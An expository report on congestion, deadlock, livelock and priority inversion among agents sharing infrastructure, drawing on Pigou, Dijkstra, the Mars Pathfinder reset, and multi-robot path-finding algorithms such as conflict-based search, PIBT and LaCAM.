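# Congestion, deadlock and priority conflicts among autonomous agents that share scarce infrastructure

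## What congestion, deadlock and priority conflicts are

Warehouse robots, aircraft, delivery drones, driverless taxis and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) often need the same aisle, runway, junction or server at the same moment. Each follows its own instructions, and different companies often own them. This can lead to congestion, where too much demand slows the shared resource down; deadlock, where a group of agents block one another permanently; or a priority conflict, where agents go in the wrong order. Economists and computer scientists developed much of the theory between 1920 and 1990, for roads and for the programs inside a single computer, and it applies to robots with few changes.

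Congestion, deadlock and priority conflicts can all occur where two warehouse aisles cross. Suppose each aisle has two lanes and robots keep to the right, so the crossing consists of four floor squares and a robot driving straight across uses two of them in turn. If the crossing can pass 20 robots a minute and 30 arrive, it becomes congested. The queue grows by ten robots a minute, and each robot that joins it lengthens the wait of those behind. Deadlock occurs if four robots arrive together, one from each side, and each moves onto its first square. The northbound robot then needs the westbound robot's square, the westbound needs the southbound's, the southbound needs the eastbound's, and the eastbound needs the northbound's. None of them can move until somebody intervenes. A priority conflict occurs if an eastbound robot carrying empty cartons is ahead of one carrying a parcel for a truck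 that leaves in two minutes. The parcel waits behind the cartons because nothing at the crossing takes the truck's departure into account.

### Congestion

Congestion is the loss of service that users impose on one another as demand nears or exceeds capacity. Capacity is the number of agents, or the amount of traffic, a resource can serve in a given time. An overload is a period when demand exceeds capacity. Throughput is the number of tasks or arrivals the whole system completes per unit of time. During an overload, throughput stops rising with demand, and in some systems it falls.

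The English economist Arthur Pigou described the basic mechanism of congestion in 1920, using two roads between the same two places. In the modern version of his example, a long, wide road always takes an hour, and a short, narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of all drivers uses it. Drivers who care only about their own journey always choose the narrow road, since it never takes more than an hour and takes less if anybody stays off it. So everybody chooses it, *x* equals 1, and everybody travels for an hour.

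A planner who could assign drivers to roads could shorten the average journey. If a share *x* takes the narrow road, the average is *x*·*x* + (1 − *x*)·1 hours, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This is smallest at *x* = ½, where it equals ¾ of an hour, or 45 minutes. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take 30 minutes. When drivers choose selfishly, the average journey is 4/3 as long as this minimum, a ratio game theorists call the price of anarchy.

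The gap arises because drivers on the narrow road delay others without bearing that delay themselves, which economists call an externality. When a few more drivers join the narrow road, each spends *x* hours on it, and together they slow the share *x* of drivers already there. The two effects are equal in size, so each newcomer adds 2*x* hours to the total time spent on the narrow road but experiences only *x* of them. The group does best when 2*x* equals the hour that the wide road takes, but drivers keep joining until *x* alone does. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time would close the gap. Traffic would settle at an even split, where 30 minutes of driving plus the toll is equivalent to an hour on the wide road. Drivers would be no better off, because the whole gain, worth an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, would go to whoever collects the toll. This partly explains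 why congestion charges are easier to justify on paper than to introduce.

Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that the two-road ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible in a network of any size whose delays are affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic. That result assumes each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. When each agent noticeably slows the others, the worst ratio rises to 5/2. Robots at a crossing are closer to this second case.

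Selfish routing does far more damage when delays rise steeply. A queue typically stays short until a resource is almost full and then grows rapidly. A delay of *x*¹⁰ hours on the narrow road models this. Selfish drivers still all take the narrow road and still need an hour. The best split keeps about 79 per cent of them on it and cuts the average travel time to roughly 17 minutes. Near capacity, removing a fifth of the users can therefore help more than any improvement to the resource.

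Adding a road can even make everyone's journey longer. In an example that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968, drivers can choose between two routes, each with one wide one-hour road and one narrow road of the kind above. They split evenly, and each journey takes 90 minutes. Then a free, instant link opens between the midpoints, which lets drivers take both narrow roads. Each driver gains by doing so whatever the others do, so everybody does it, and the journey takes two hours.

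### Deadlock

Congested robots at least keep moving. In a deadlock each agent in a group waits for something that another member holds, so none of them can ever move. The standard analysis is half a century old: Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, surveyed the problem as it arose among programs on one computer, and they used cars jammed around the four sides of a square as their everyday illustration. Floor space plays the part of the computer's disks and files. They found that a deadlock arises only when four conditions hold together:

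- **Mutual exclusion.** Only one agent at a time can use a resource. Two robots cannot stand on one square.
- **Hold and wait.** Agents keep what they have while they wait for more. A robot cannot leave its square before it gets the next one.
- **No pre-emption.** Nobody can take a resource away from an agent that is still using it. No crane lifts robots off the floor.
- **Circular wait.** There is a closed chain of agents, each holding what the next one needs.

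A program can test for circular wait by drawing an arrow from each resource an agent holds to the resource that agent is requesting. If there is one of each resource and the other three conditions hold, there is a deadlock if and only if the arrows form a loop. If a resource has interchangeable copies, such as four identical charging stations, a loop shows only that a deadlock is possible, because an agent outside the loop may release a copy that a waiting agent can use.

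The best-known illustration of deadlock comes from Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit at a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. Each philosopher thinks, gets hungry, picks up the left fork, picks up the right fork, eats, and puts both down. This works until all five get hungry at once and each picks up the left fork. Every right fork is then in a neighbour's hand, and all four conditions for deadlock hold. Researchers now also run this scenario with language-model agents, which are programs built on AI text models.

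Removing any one condition prevents the philosophers' deadlock, but each removal has a different drawback. The host can remove mutual exclusion by buying five more forks, but for many resources nobody can do the equivalent. Coffman and colleagues note, for example, that several programs can share a file only while none of them is changing it. For the other three conditions, they list rules that they credit to J. W. Havender of IBM. Hold and wait disappears if a philosopher must pick up both forks at once or neither. In a computer or a warehouse, that means reserving everything at the start, which leaves much of it idle for long periods. Allowing pre-emption means that a philosopher who cannot get the second fork puts down the first. This does no harm with forks, but interrupting a half-finished job on a machine may ruin it.

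Circular wait cannot occur if all agents take resources in one agreed order. Suppose the forks are numbered from 0 to 4 and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four of them behave as before, and the one between forks 4 and 0 now starts with fork 0. Dijkstra proved in a later note, *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, that nobody then waits forever. If somebody did, the holder of the fork they wanted would also have to be waiting forever, and for a higher-numbered fork, because everyone takes forks in rising order. The holder of that fork would be waiting for a higher one still, and this cannot continue past fork 4. Dijkstra called the method ugly because the numbering is arbitrary, and he accepted it only where agents use the shared items so briefly that waits are rare and very short. That reservation matters for a busy aisle,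 where a robot may hold its lower-numbered squares for a long time while it waits for the next.

All of these rules are forms of prevention, in which the designer ensures in advance that one of the conditions for deadlock can never hold. Avoidance leaves the conditions in place and checks each request as it comes. A supervisor grants a request only if the result is a safe state, one from which there is still some order in which every agent can finish. At the philosophers' table, the supervisor can safely hand out four left forks, because one of the four philosophers can still reach a right fork, eat and release both. It must refuse the fifth. The supervisor needs to know beforehand how much each agent might ask for, and if it assumes the worst, it will refuse some harmless requests. Coffman and colleagues warn that a priority rule must choose only among safe requests, since granting the most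 urgent request regardless of safety can itself create a deadlock.

Detection with recovery lets deadlocks happen. A program looks for loops of arrows, and when it finds one, it cancels a task or seizes a resource, preferably the one whose loss matters least. At the crossing, one robot backs out. Coffman and colleagues preferred prevention wherever its constraints were tolerable, but they lacked good measurements of the overhead of avoidance and detection. They wrote that deadlock had so far been little more than an isolated debugging problem, and they expected that to change as more users shared more expensive systems. Roboticists still use a similar division. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of how robots get past each other in tight spaces, sorts methods into proactive ones that plan around deadlocks and reactive ones that respond once a deadlock is imminent.

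### Livelock and starvation

A rule that removes deadlock can cause livelock, a state in which agents keep acting but make no progress. Suppose the dining philosophers all put down the first fork when the second is taken, and act in perfect step. They all pick up the left fork, find the right one gone, put the left one down and start again. Dijkstra called this "After you"-"After you" blocking and rejected any solution that allowed it, however improbable it was. The thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a warehouse version, in which two storage machines head for the same shelf. Each detects the other and retreats, and if they keep doing so in step, both keep moving but neither serves the shelf.

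Livelocks persist because of symmetry or repetition, and the remedies disrupt one or the other. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a controller for robots that approach each other symmetrically at a doorway or an intersection. It detects the symmetry early and slightly changes the robots' speeds so that one crosses after the other. In the intersection tests it produced no collisions and succeeded every time. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) deals with pairs of robots that push each other back and forth. Its program counts how often one robot has pushed a specific other robot aside, and once the count passes a limit, it forces the pushed robot to try a different way.

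In starvation, the system makes progress but passes over one agent indefinitely while it serves others. For example, a philosopher's two neighbours may take turns so that at least one of them is always eating, and the philosopher's two forks are then never free at the same time. Dijkstra pointed out that his own deadlock-free solution had this weakness, and he suggested adding a "very hungry" state to deal with it. Chandy and Misra, in a paper that extends the dining problem to "drinking philosophers", set out the principle that somebody must win each conflict and that fairness requires the winner not always to be the same one. One common way to achieve this is to raise an agent's priority as it waits. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) describes a robot-routing method in which a robot's priority rises a little at every time step and drops when the robot reaches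 its goal, so each robot that is still waiting eventually ranks first.

### Priority inversion

A priority conflict is a dispute, or a faulty rule, about which agent goes first. In a dispute, two companies might each insist that their own delivery is the urgent one. Faulty rules are harder to spot. One example is priority inversion, in which a less urgent agent delays an urgent one by holding a resource that the urgent one needs.

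Some delay to high-priority jobs is unavoidable. If a low-priority job is halfway through updating a shared record, a high-priority job that needs the record has to wait for it to finish. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) addresses the further delay that a third job can cause. Suppose the low-priority job has locked the record, the high-priority job is waiting for it, and a medium-priority job that doesn't need the record becomes ready to run. The computer switches to the medium-priority job because it outranks the low-priority one, which stops while still holding the lock. The high-priority job must then wait for the medium-priority job and any others like it that arrive in the meantime, with no limit on how long that can take.

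The famous case is NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997 and whose computer began to reset itself within days. The Associated Press reported the second reset in just over three days in *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* (1997), in which an official compared the machine to a home computer that has too many things to do at once. Controllers took the problem for congestion and planned to schedule activities one after another.

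In December of that year Jones (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, circulated a summary of a talk about the real cause by an executive of Wind River, the company that made the spacecraft's operating system. Eight days later Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team, replied with a corrected account. The computer worked in cycles of an eighth of a second. In each cycle a distribution task handed out data from the instruments and a scheduling task, which had the highest priority of the ordinary tasks, set up the next round. The scheduling task also checked that the distribution task had finished. A task that collected weather data ranked near the bottom. Now and then the following happened:

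1. The weather task took a lock on an internal list.
2. Several medium-priority tasks became ready and interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks went on running, so the weather task could not finish and the lock stayed shut.
5. The scheduling task woke up, found that the distribution task had missed its deadline, and reset the computer.

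According to Reeves, the resets destroyed no data the lander had already collected, but each one ended the day's activities. His team reproduced the fault in the laboratory in less than 18 hours, and the cause was obvious once they had a trace of it.

The fix was priority inheritance, a rule that Sha and colleagues had analysed seven years earlier. A job that blocks more urgent ones runs at the priority of the most urgent job it blocks until it releases the lock. On Pathfinder, the weather task would briefly take on the distribution task's priority, finish with the list ahead of all the medium-priority work, and release the lock. Wind River's system already offered this option, but the company had left it off for speed in the component concerned. Reeves's team had switched it on for other locks but missed this one. The setting applied to every lock of that type on the spacecraft, so the team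 tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars, where it ended the resets.

The first explanation was partly right, because heavy load did trigger the fault. A NASA engineer quoted in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) said that the team had tested all the tasks at high rates before launch, but never all at once, and Reeves says that the lander sent more data than anyone had planned for. But the weather task needed only a moment of computer time, and the rule for allocating time kept it from getting that moment. Spacing out the activities would probably have made the resets rarer, but the lander would have done less science each day and the fault would have remained.

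Inheritance limits how long an urgent job waits, since each less urgent job can delay it by at most one stretch of locked work, but those delays can add up. Inheritance also does not prevent deadlock when two jobs take the same two locks in opposite order, so Sha and colleagues recommend a fixed order for the locks, as with the forks. Their stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, prevents deadlock and limits the wait to a single stretch of locked work, but the designer must know in advance which jobs may use which locks. The basic rule can also fail when a job holds two locks, one inside the other. When the job releases the inner lock, it returns to the priority it had when it took that lock. If an urgent job began waiting for the outer lock in the meantime, the holder loses its inherited priority too early and the inversion can start again.

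Roboticists have adopted the idea almost unchanged. In the method from *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents*, a robot that blocks a higher-priority one inherits that priority and moves out of the way, and it can pass the priority on to any robot blocking it in turn. In the queue at the crossing, the cartons would inherit the urgency of the parcel behind them and go first.

### Planners, auctions and protocols

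A central planner is a single body that decides which agent uses what and when. Dijkstra proposed something similar for programs. One process, which he called a secretary, made all the decisions about shared data, and the other programs had to call on it and sleep until it released them. In Pigou's example, the planner is whoever sends half the drivers down the wide road. A planner can find the best overall arrangement, which no driver can do alone, but it needs up-to-date information about everyone and enough computing power to use it in time.

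An auction allocates a resource by bids and payments. Like the toll on Pigou's narrow road, it charges users for the space they take from others, and it also reveals information that a planner would otherwise have to guess. Ideally, an auction is strategyproof, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting what it wants. Selling one item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid has this property, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Auctions are harder to design when agents need combinations of items. If forks are sold in separate auctions, a philosopher who wins only one of the two they need has paid for a fork they can't use, and may hold on to it while a neighbour needs it.

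A protocol is a fixed rule that each agent follows by itself, such as first come first served, numbered forks or priority inheritance. Nobody has to gather information in one place, and agents can often follow the rule by observing only their neighbours. But the designer has to foresee the situations in which the rule will apply. If the protocol leaves out urgency, as the one at the crossing did, agents that follow it will keep ignoring urgency.

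Four questions help in judging any of these mechanisms: who decides, what they must know, who could cheat, and what happens when the mechanism fails. Who could cheat depends heavily on who owns the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, where agents share a goal and still fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. Pathfinder's tasks all served one mission and one team had set their priorities, so the resets were pure miscoordination. Pigou's drivers have different goals, and if half of them are told to take the wide road, each driver in that half can save almost half an hour by disobeying. If the robots at the crossing belonged to rival firms and each firm could label its own parcels, the firms would soon label every parcel urgent.

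Dijkstra saw that if a program stops while it holds the shared lock, all the programs that need the lock will stop too, and that a secretary breaking down would have the same effect. Pathfinder's designers assumed that a failure of this kind would happen eventually, so they gave the computer a deadline to check and a safe way to restart. As a result, they lost some afternoons of work to a faulty priority rule on Mars, but the mission remained intact.

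## Planning collision-free routes for many robots

Each of the four robots that deadlocked at the warehouse crossing was following a sensible route, but the routes conflicted. A program that knew all four routes could have prevented the deadlock by briefly holding one robot back. Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the task of computing routes for many agents on one map so that no two collide. One program usually chooses every move of every robot, which makes MAPF a nearly pure form of central planning. The main obstacle is computing time, and the algorithms below differ mostly in what they give up to reduce it.

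### The problem

Papers on MAPF long used differing rules without always stating them, so Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out a common definition. The map is a graph, meaning a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). On a warehouse floor each vertex is a square, and edges join neighbouring squares. Each robot has a start vertex and a target vertex. Time passes in equal steps, and in each step a robot either waits or moves along one edge. A plan gives every robot a path. If π<sub>i</sub>(t) is the vertex where robot *i* stands at step *t*, a valid plan contains neither of these:

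- **Vertex conflict.** Two robots stand on the same vertex at the same step: π<sub>i</sub>(t) = π<sub>j</sub>(t).
- **Edge conflict.** Two robots swap places along one edge: π<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = π<sub>j</sub>(t) and π<sub>j</sub>(t+1) = π<sub>i</sub>(t).

Stern and colleagues call the swap a "swapping conflict" and use "edge conflict" only for two robots that travel along an edge in the same direction, but many other papers, like this report, call the swap an edge conflict.

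Most planners of the kind this section covers let a robot enter a square in the same step as another robot leaves it. This removes the deadlock at the crossing, because all four robots can move at once, each into the square ahead. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) gives an example in which nine robots fill a 3-by-3 grid. Even with no empty square, they can sort themselves into numerical order in four steps by rotating in loops. Real robots need precise timing to move this way, and some versions of MAPF forbid it.

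Two measures of a plan's quality are common. The sum of costs adds up the steps each robot takes to reach its target for good, including waits. The makespan is the number of steps until the last robot arrives. A plan that minimizes one may not minimize the other. In one of Yu and LaValle's examples, three robots on an oval track must all circle the same way. If the long side of the track is 20 steps, going clockwise gives a makespan of 21 and a sum of 43, while going anticlockwise gives a makespan of 24 and a sum of 32.

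In the standard version of the problem, a robot that reaches its target stays there and blocks it. Some researchers study an easier version in which robots vanish on arrival. The difference greatly affects test results.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

The direct approach treats all the robots as one large agent and searches over their joint positions. On a grid each robot has up to five options per step (four moves and a wait), so *n* robots have up to 5<sup>n</sup> joint options, as Arita and Okumura (2026) point out in *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*. That is 625 for four robots and about 95 trillion for twenty.

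Better algorithms avoid most of this work, but probably none can avoid it on every map. Yu and LaValle (2013), in *Structure and Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, proved that minimising either the sum of costs or the makespan is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found the best plan quickly, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would also quickly solve a large family of hard problems, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Surynek had already sketched a proof for the makespan in *An Optimization Variant of Multi-Robot Path Planning Is Intractable*.

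Yu and LaValle's proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into a problem of routing robots. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". In the extended version of the paper, each variable becomes a strip with an upper and a lower lane, which one robot must cross from left to right. Each clause becomes a robot that must travel from right to left through one of three lanes, one for each part of the clause. If a variable is true, its robot takes the lower lane, leaving the upper lane clear for robots whose clauses require the variable to be true. If it is false, the lanes swap roles. With *m* clauses, every robot needs at least *m* + 2 steps. All the robots can arrive in exactly that time only if the 3SAT problem has a solution, because otherwise some clause robot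 would meet a variable robot head-on in each of its three lanes. Choosing lanes that let every robot arrive in that time is therefore as hard as solving 3SAT.

The hardness result applies only to finding an exact optimum in the worst case, and many practical instances are easy. Yu and LaValle say that the problem of finding a valid plan, optimal or not, is largely solved, since work from 1984 shows that the number of moves needed grows no faster than the cube of the number of vertices. Finding an optimal plan also becomes tractable if the robots are interchangeable, so that any robot may go to any target. Two robots that meet head-on can then exchange targets. The problem is NP-hard again if there are two teams and robots are interchangeable only within their own team.

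The 2013 proof left a gap that mattered for warehouses, because their floors are flat. *Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids* points out that the early hardness results apply mostly to graphs that cannot be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing edges. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, extended the hardness results to planar graphs, which can be drawn that way.

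### Conflict-based search

The standard way to find an optimal plan is conflict-based search, which Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) describe in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*. It plans each robot's route ignoring the others and resolves collisions only where they occur. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, still call it the state-of-the-art optimal algorithm.

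Take a 3-by-3 grid. Robot A has to go from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side, and robot B from the middle of the bottom to the middle of the top. The search runs as follows:

1. The program finds a shortest path for each robot alone. Each takes two steps, through the centre, so the sum of costs is 4.
2. It compares the two paths step by step and finds both robots in the centre at step 1.
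3. In any valid plan, at least one of them must be somewhere else at that moment. So the program creates two branches. One bars A from the centre at step 1, and the other bars B.
4. In each branch it replans only for the robot with the new constraint. A's best option is to wait one step and cross behind B, which takes three steps and brings the sum to 5. The branch for B is the mirror image and also costs 5.
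5. The program picks the cheapest open branch, finds no conflict in it, and returns that plan.

If the branch had contained another conflict, the program would have split it again, so the branches form what Sharon and colleagues call a constraint tree. To replan a robot's route, the program runs an ordinary single-robot search over pairs of place and time, skipping any pair that a constraint rules out.

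The plan is optimal for two reasons. A branch's plan is never longer than any valid plan within that branch, because each robot takes the shortest path its constraints allow. A split never loses a valid plan, because two robots cannot both be in the centre at step 1, so every valid plan obeys at least one of the two new constraints. Once the open branch with the shortest plan is free of conflicts, no other branch can contain a shorter valid plan.

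The method becomes slow because each conflict can double the number of branches. With ten separate copies of the 3-by-3 grid, each with its own crossing pair, the initial paths take 40 time steps in total and the best plan takes 50. Every split adds 1 step, so every branch with fewer than ten splits takes less than 50, and the program has to examine all of them before it can accept a plan. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 branches for ten trivial conflicts, and thirty pairs would require more than a billion. A program that detects that the pairs never interact can solve each grid separately, and Sharon and colleagues used a similar step in some of their tests. Robots on one crowded floor do not divide into independent groups like this.

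Sharon and colleagues bound the number of branches by 2<sup>|V| × C*</sup>, where |V| is the number of vertices and C* is the cost of the best plan. For the single 3-by-3 grid this gives 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion, although the program created only three. *Revisiting the Complexity Analysis of Conflict-Based Search* (2021) lowered the bound by a factor of at least 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> on every benchmark it examined, mostly because the old bound was so loose. In practice, the number of branches still grows steeply with the number of robots. On an open 8-by-8 grid, conflict-based search averaged 10 branches with three robots, 3,225 with ten and 24,871 with fifteen, counting only the cases that it and its strongest rivals all solved within five minutes.

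The shape of the map also affects how much work the search takes. In a corridor, one conflict quickly rules out every short plan. In open space, robots have many equally short paths, and the search may have to check them one by one to find that they collide. Sharon and colleagues give an example in which two robots have four shortest paths each and all 16 combinations collide. Conflict-based search examined 54 states in this example, while a direct search over joint positions needed 8. A variant of the method merges two robots that keep colliding into a single joint agent, and it solved some problems up to ten times faster than earlier approaches.

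Conflict-based search finds a plan whenever one exists, but it may never stop if there is none. For example, if two robots have to swap ends in a corridor with no passing place, its search tree grows forever. Sharon and colleagues suggest first running a separate test to check whether a solution exists.

### Prioritized planning and priority-based search

Conflict-based search keeps both ways of settling each conflict open, whereas prioritized planning, which dates from 1987, settles every conflict in advance by ranking the robots. Each robot in turn gets the shortest path that avoids those of the robots ranked above it, and the program keeps a table of which square is taken at which step. This method needs only one search per robot. On the 3-by-3 grid, it finds the best plan whichever robot ranks first, because the other waits one step.

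Prioritized planning fails on a much smaller map, a T-shaped track with left, middle and right cells in a row and a side cell attached to the middle. Robot 1 has to go from left to right and robot 2 from right to left. If robot 1 ranks first, it enters the middle at step 1 and the right cell at step 2, and stays there. Robot 2 cannot leave the right cell at step 1 because the middle is occupied, and at step 2 it can neither stay nor swap places with robot 1. If robot 2 ranks first, robot 1 is trapped in the same way.

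A joint plan does exist:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | right |
| 1 | middle | right |
| 2 | side | middle |
| 3 | middle | left |
| 4 | right | left |

The sum of costs is 7, and conflict-based search would find a plan that good. Prioritized planning cannot, because one robot has to step aside for the other, and the planner computes the highest-priority robot's path as if the floor were empty. Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) used a similar example in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* to prove that some solvable problems have no solution under any fixed ranking of the robots.

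In other cases a working ranking exists, but the program has used the wrong one. Ma and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells with a side cell next to the third. Robot 1 must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot 2 from cell 3 to cell 2. If robot 2 ranks first, it parks in cell 2 and traps robot 1 in cell 1. If robot 1 ranks first, robot 2 moves into the side cell, lets robot 1 pass, and then goes to cell 2. There are *M*! possible rankings of *M* robots, or more than three million for ten robots, so trying them all is impractical.

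Priority-based search, which Ma and colleagues introduced, builds the ranking as it goes. It starts with no ranking and a shortest path for every robot. When two paths collide, it creates two branches, one for each way of ranking that pair, and in each it replans for the lower-ranked robot and any others whose paths now collide with a higher-ranked robot's. It follows the branch with the shorter total path length first and turns back only if that branch yields no collision-free plan. In the corridor, the initial paths collide in cell 2 at step 1. Ranking robot 2 higher leaves robot 1 without a path, so the plan comes from ranking robot 1 higher.

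This repairs bad rankings but does not help on the T-shaped track, where the program fails with both rankings and reports that there is no solution. It also leaves some plans slightly worse than necessary. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the shortest makespan, 7 steps, requires robot 1 to go first at one junction and robot 2 to go first at the next. With any fixed ranking, the makespan is at least 8 steps.

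The tests suggest that such cases are uncommon. On 20-by-20 grids, priority-based search produced plans no more than 4 per cent worse than optimal in cases that conflict-based search could also solve. Rankings fixed in advance gave results more than 5 per cent worse, often much worse, and often found no plan at all. The ranking that failed most often put robots with short journeys first, and these robots arrived early and then blocked the others. On a large map from a video game, priority-based search planned for 600 robots in about 35 seconds and examined only about 183 branches. The robots in that test vanished on arrival, which removed the most common cause of failure.

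A warehouse's layout can remove that cause. Ma and colleagues call a problem well-formed if every robot can wait at its start and its target indefinitely without blocking anyone. Prioritized planning then always finds collision-free routes, whatever the ranking, because in the worst case each robot can stay at its start until all the higher-ranked ones have arrived. The T-shaped track is not well-formed, because each robot starts on the other's target.

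### Priority inheritance with backtracking

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) introduced PIBT, a method that plans one step at a time and changes the robots' priority ranking as they move. It applies to robots the same idea of priority inheritance that ended the Pathfinder resets.

*winPIBT* (2019) notes that priority inversion can also occur among moving robots. It happens when a low-ranked robot is in the way of a top-ranked one, and a middle-ranked robot takes the only free square the low-ranked robot could have moved to.

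For each time step the program does the following:

1. It takes the robots in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. For the current robot it lists the neighbouring squares and the robot's own square, with those nearest the target first. It breaks ties at random.
3. It picks the first square on the list that no robot has yet claimed for the next step and that would not involve a swap.
4. If a robot whose move is still undecided stands there, that robot inherits the priority and must choose at once, by the same procedure. It may push another robot in turn.
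5. If the pushed robot finds a square, both moves stand. If it cannot, the program backtracks: the pushed robot stays where it is, and the robot that pushed it takes the next square on its own list.
6. When every robot has a move, they all move together. The priority of each robot still travelling rises a little, and that of each robot that has arrived drops.

A floor with two rows of three squares, slightly larger than the T-shaped track, shows how the procedure works. Robot 1 goes from the top left to the top right, robot 2 goes the opposite way, and robot 1 has the higher priority. At step 1, robot 1 moves to the top middle. Robot 2 would have moved there too, so it stays in its corner. At step 2, robot 1 claims that corner. Robot 2 inherits robot 1's priority and must leave, but the two cannot swap places, so robot 2 moves down to the bottom row. Robot 1 has arrived, and its priority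 drops. If the tie-break then sends robot 2 along the bottom row, it reaches the top left at step 5, and the sum of costs is 7. The best plan costs 6, because robot 2 could have moved down at step 1. PIBT does not find this plan because at step 1 nothing was pushing robot 2, and moving down would have taken it further from its target.

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot reaches its target in finite time, however many robots there are, if every pair of neighbouring squares lies on a loop that visits no square twice. The two-row floor satisfies this, and so does any open rectangle at least two squares wide. The top robot can then always move to the square it needs. Even if every square on the loop is full, the push travels round it until the last robot moves into the square that the top robot is leaving. The top robot therefore follows a shortest path to its target, then drops in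 rank, and the next robot takes the top place. The guarantee allows long waits, though. With a thousand robots on a floor 100 steps across, the last robot to get its turn might wait about 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 steps.

The guarantee is also weaker than what Stern and colleagues require of a MAPF solution. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains that each robot reaches its target at some time, but the robots may never all be at their targets at once. A robot that has arrived may have to move again to let another pass. This matters little in a warehouse, where a robot that arrives gets a new destination.

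The guarantee fails on maps with dead ends. On the T-shaped track, the higher-ranked robot moves to the middle and then tries to push the other, which has nowhere to go. The higher-ranked robot's next-best option is to stay in the middle, so it stays, and this repeats at every later step. Both robots' priorities rise at the same rate, so the ranking never changes. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) identifies this as the reason that PIBT cannot resolve dead ends.

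The proof also assumes that a pushed robot leaves its square immediately. Many warehouse robots have to turn on the spot before they can drive in a new direction, so a pushed robot may still be on its square a step later. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* adapts the method to such robots. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) has each robot choose a short sequence of actions, such as a turn followed by a move, instead of a single action.

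PIBT is fast because it plans only one step ahead instead of searching through whole routes, but this also makes it short-sighted. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) notes that the highest-priority robot always takes its own best move, even if this delays every other robot, so the result may not be the best even for that one step and can be arbitrarily bad. Arita and Okumura describe how, in dense traffic, robots that all head straight for their targets crowd onto the same few squares, although each move looks reasonable by itself. The crowding resembles that on Pigou's narrow road, except that here a planner chooses the moves.

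### LaCAM

LaCAM (lazy constraints addition search for MAPF) uses PIBT as a component and adds the ability to backtrack. Okumura (2023), in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, describes it as a search over configurations, each of which gives the position of every robot. A configuration can have too many successors to list, so LaCAM uses PIBT to generate one good successor, moves to it, and repeats. If PIBT generates a configuration that LaCAM has already visited, LaCAM runs PIBT again with an added constraint, such as "robot 1 must be in the side cell next". Each further visit to a configuration adds different constraints, until they cover every possible successor.

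LaCAM solves the T-shaped track, where PIBT brings robot 1 to the middle and then generates the same configuration repeatedly. Once LaCAM tries sending robot 1 into the side cell, PIBT's usual moves complete the plan. In principle, the search always finds a plan if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists, but proving that no plan exists means exhausting every reachable configuration, which is feasible only for small problems.

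Okumura's improved version, LaCAM*, keeps looking for better plans after it finds the first, until its time runs out. Given unlimited time, it would find an optimal plan for any objective that adds up step by step, such as the makespan. The usual sum of costs does not add up this way, because what a robot contributes depends on whether it later leaves its target. Okumura therefore uses a close variant that counts every step except those a robot spends resting at its target. On a standard desktop computer, LaCAM* found a first plan within ten seconds for 99 per cent of 13,900 benchmark problems with up to 1,000 robots. These first plans are valid but not optimal, and the search cannot be expected to reach the optimum for a thousand robots in any useful time.

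### Which method suits which fleet

| Method | Finds a plan whenever one exists? | Quality of the plan | Scale in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based search | Yes, but may run forever if there is none | Optimal | 17 robots on an 8-by-8 grid, solved within five minutes in at least 49 of 100 cases (Sharon and colleagues) |
| Prioritized planning | No | No guarantee; often well above the optimum | About as fast as priority-based search, but with more failures (Ma and colleagues) |
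| Priority-based search | No | No guarantee; within 4 per cent of the optimum on small grids | 600 robots in 35 seconds, if they vanish on arrival (Ma and colleagues) |
| PIBT | No; on maps made of loops, each robot arrives at some point | No guarantee | 10,000 robots in a quarter of a second (Jiang and colleagues) |
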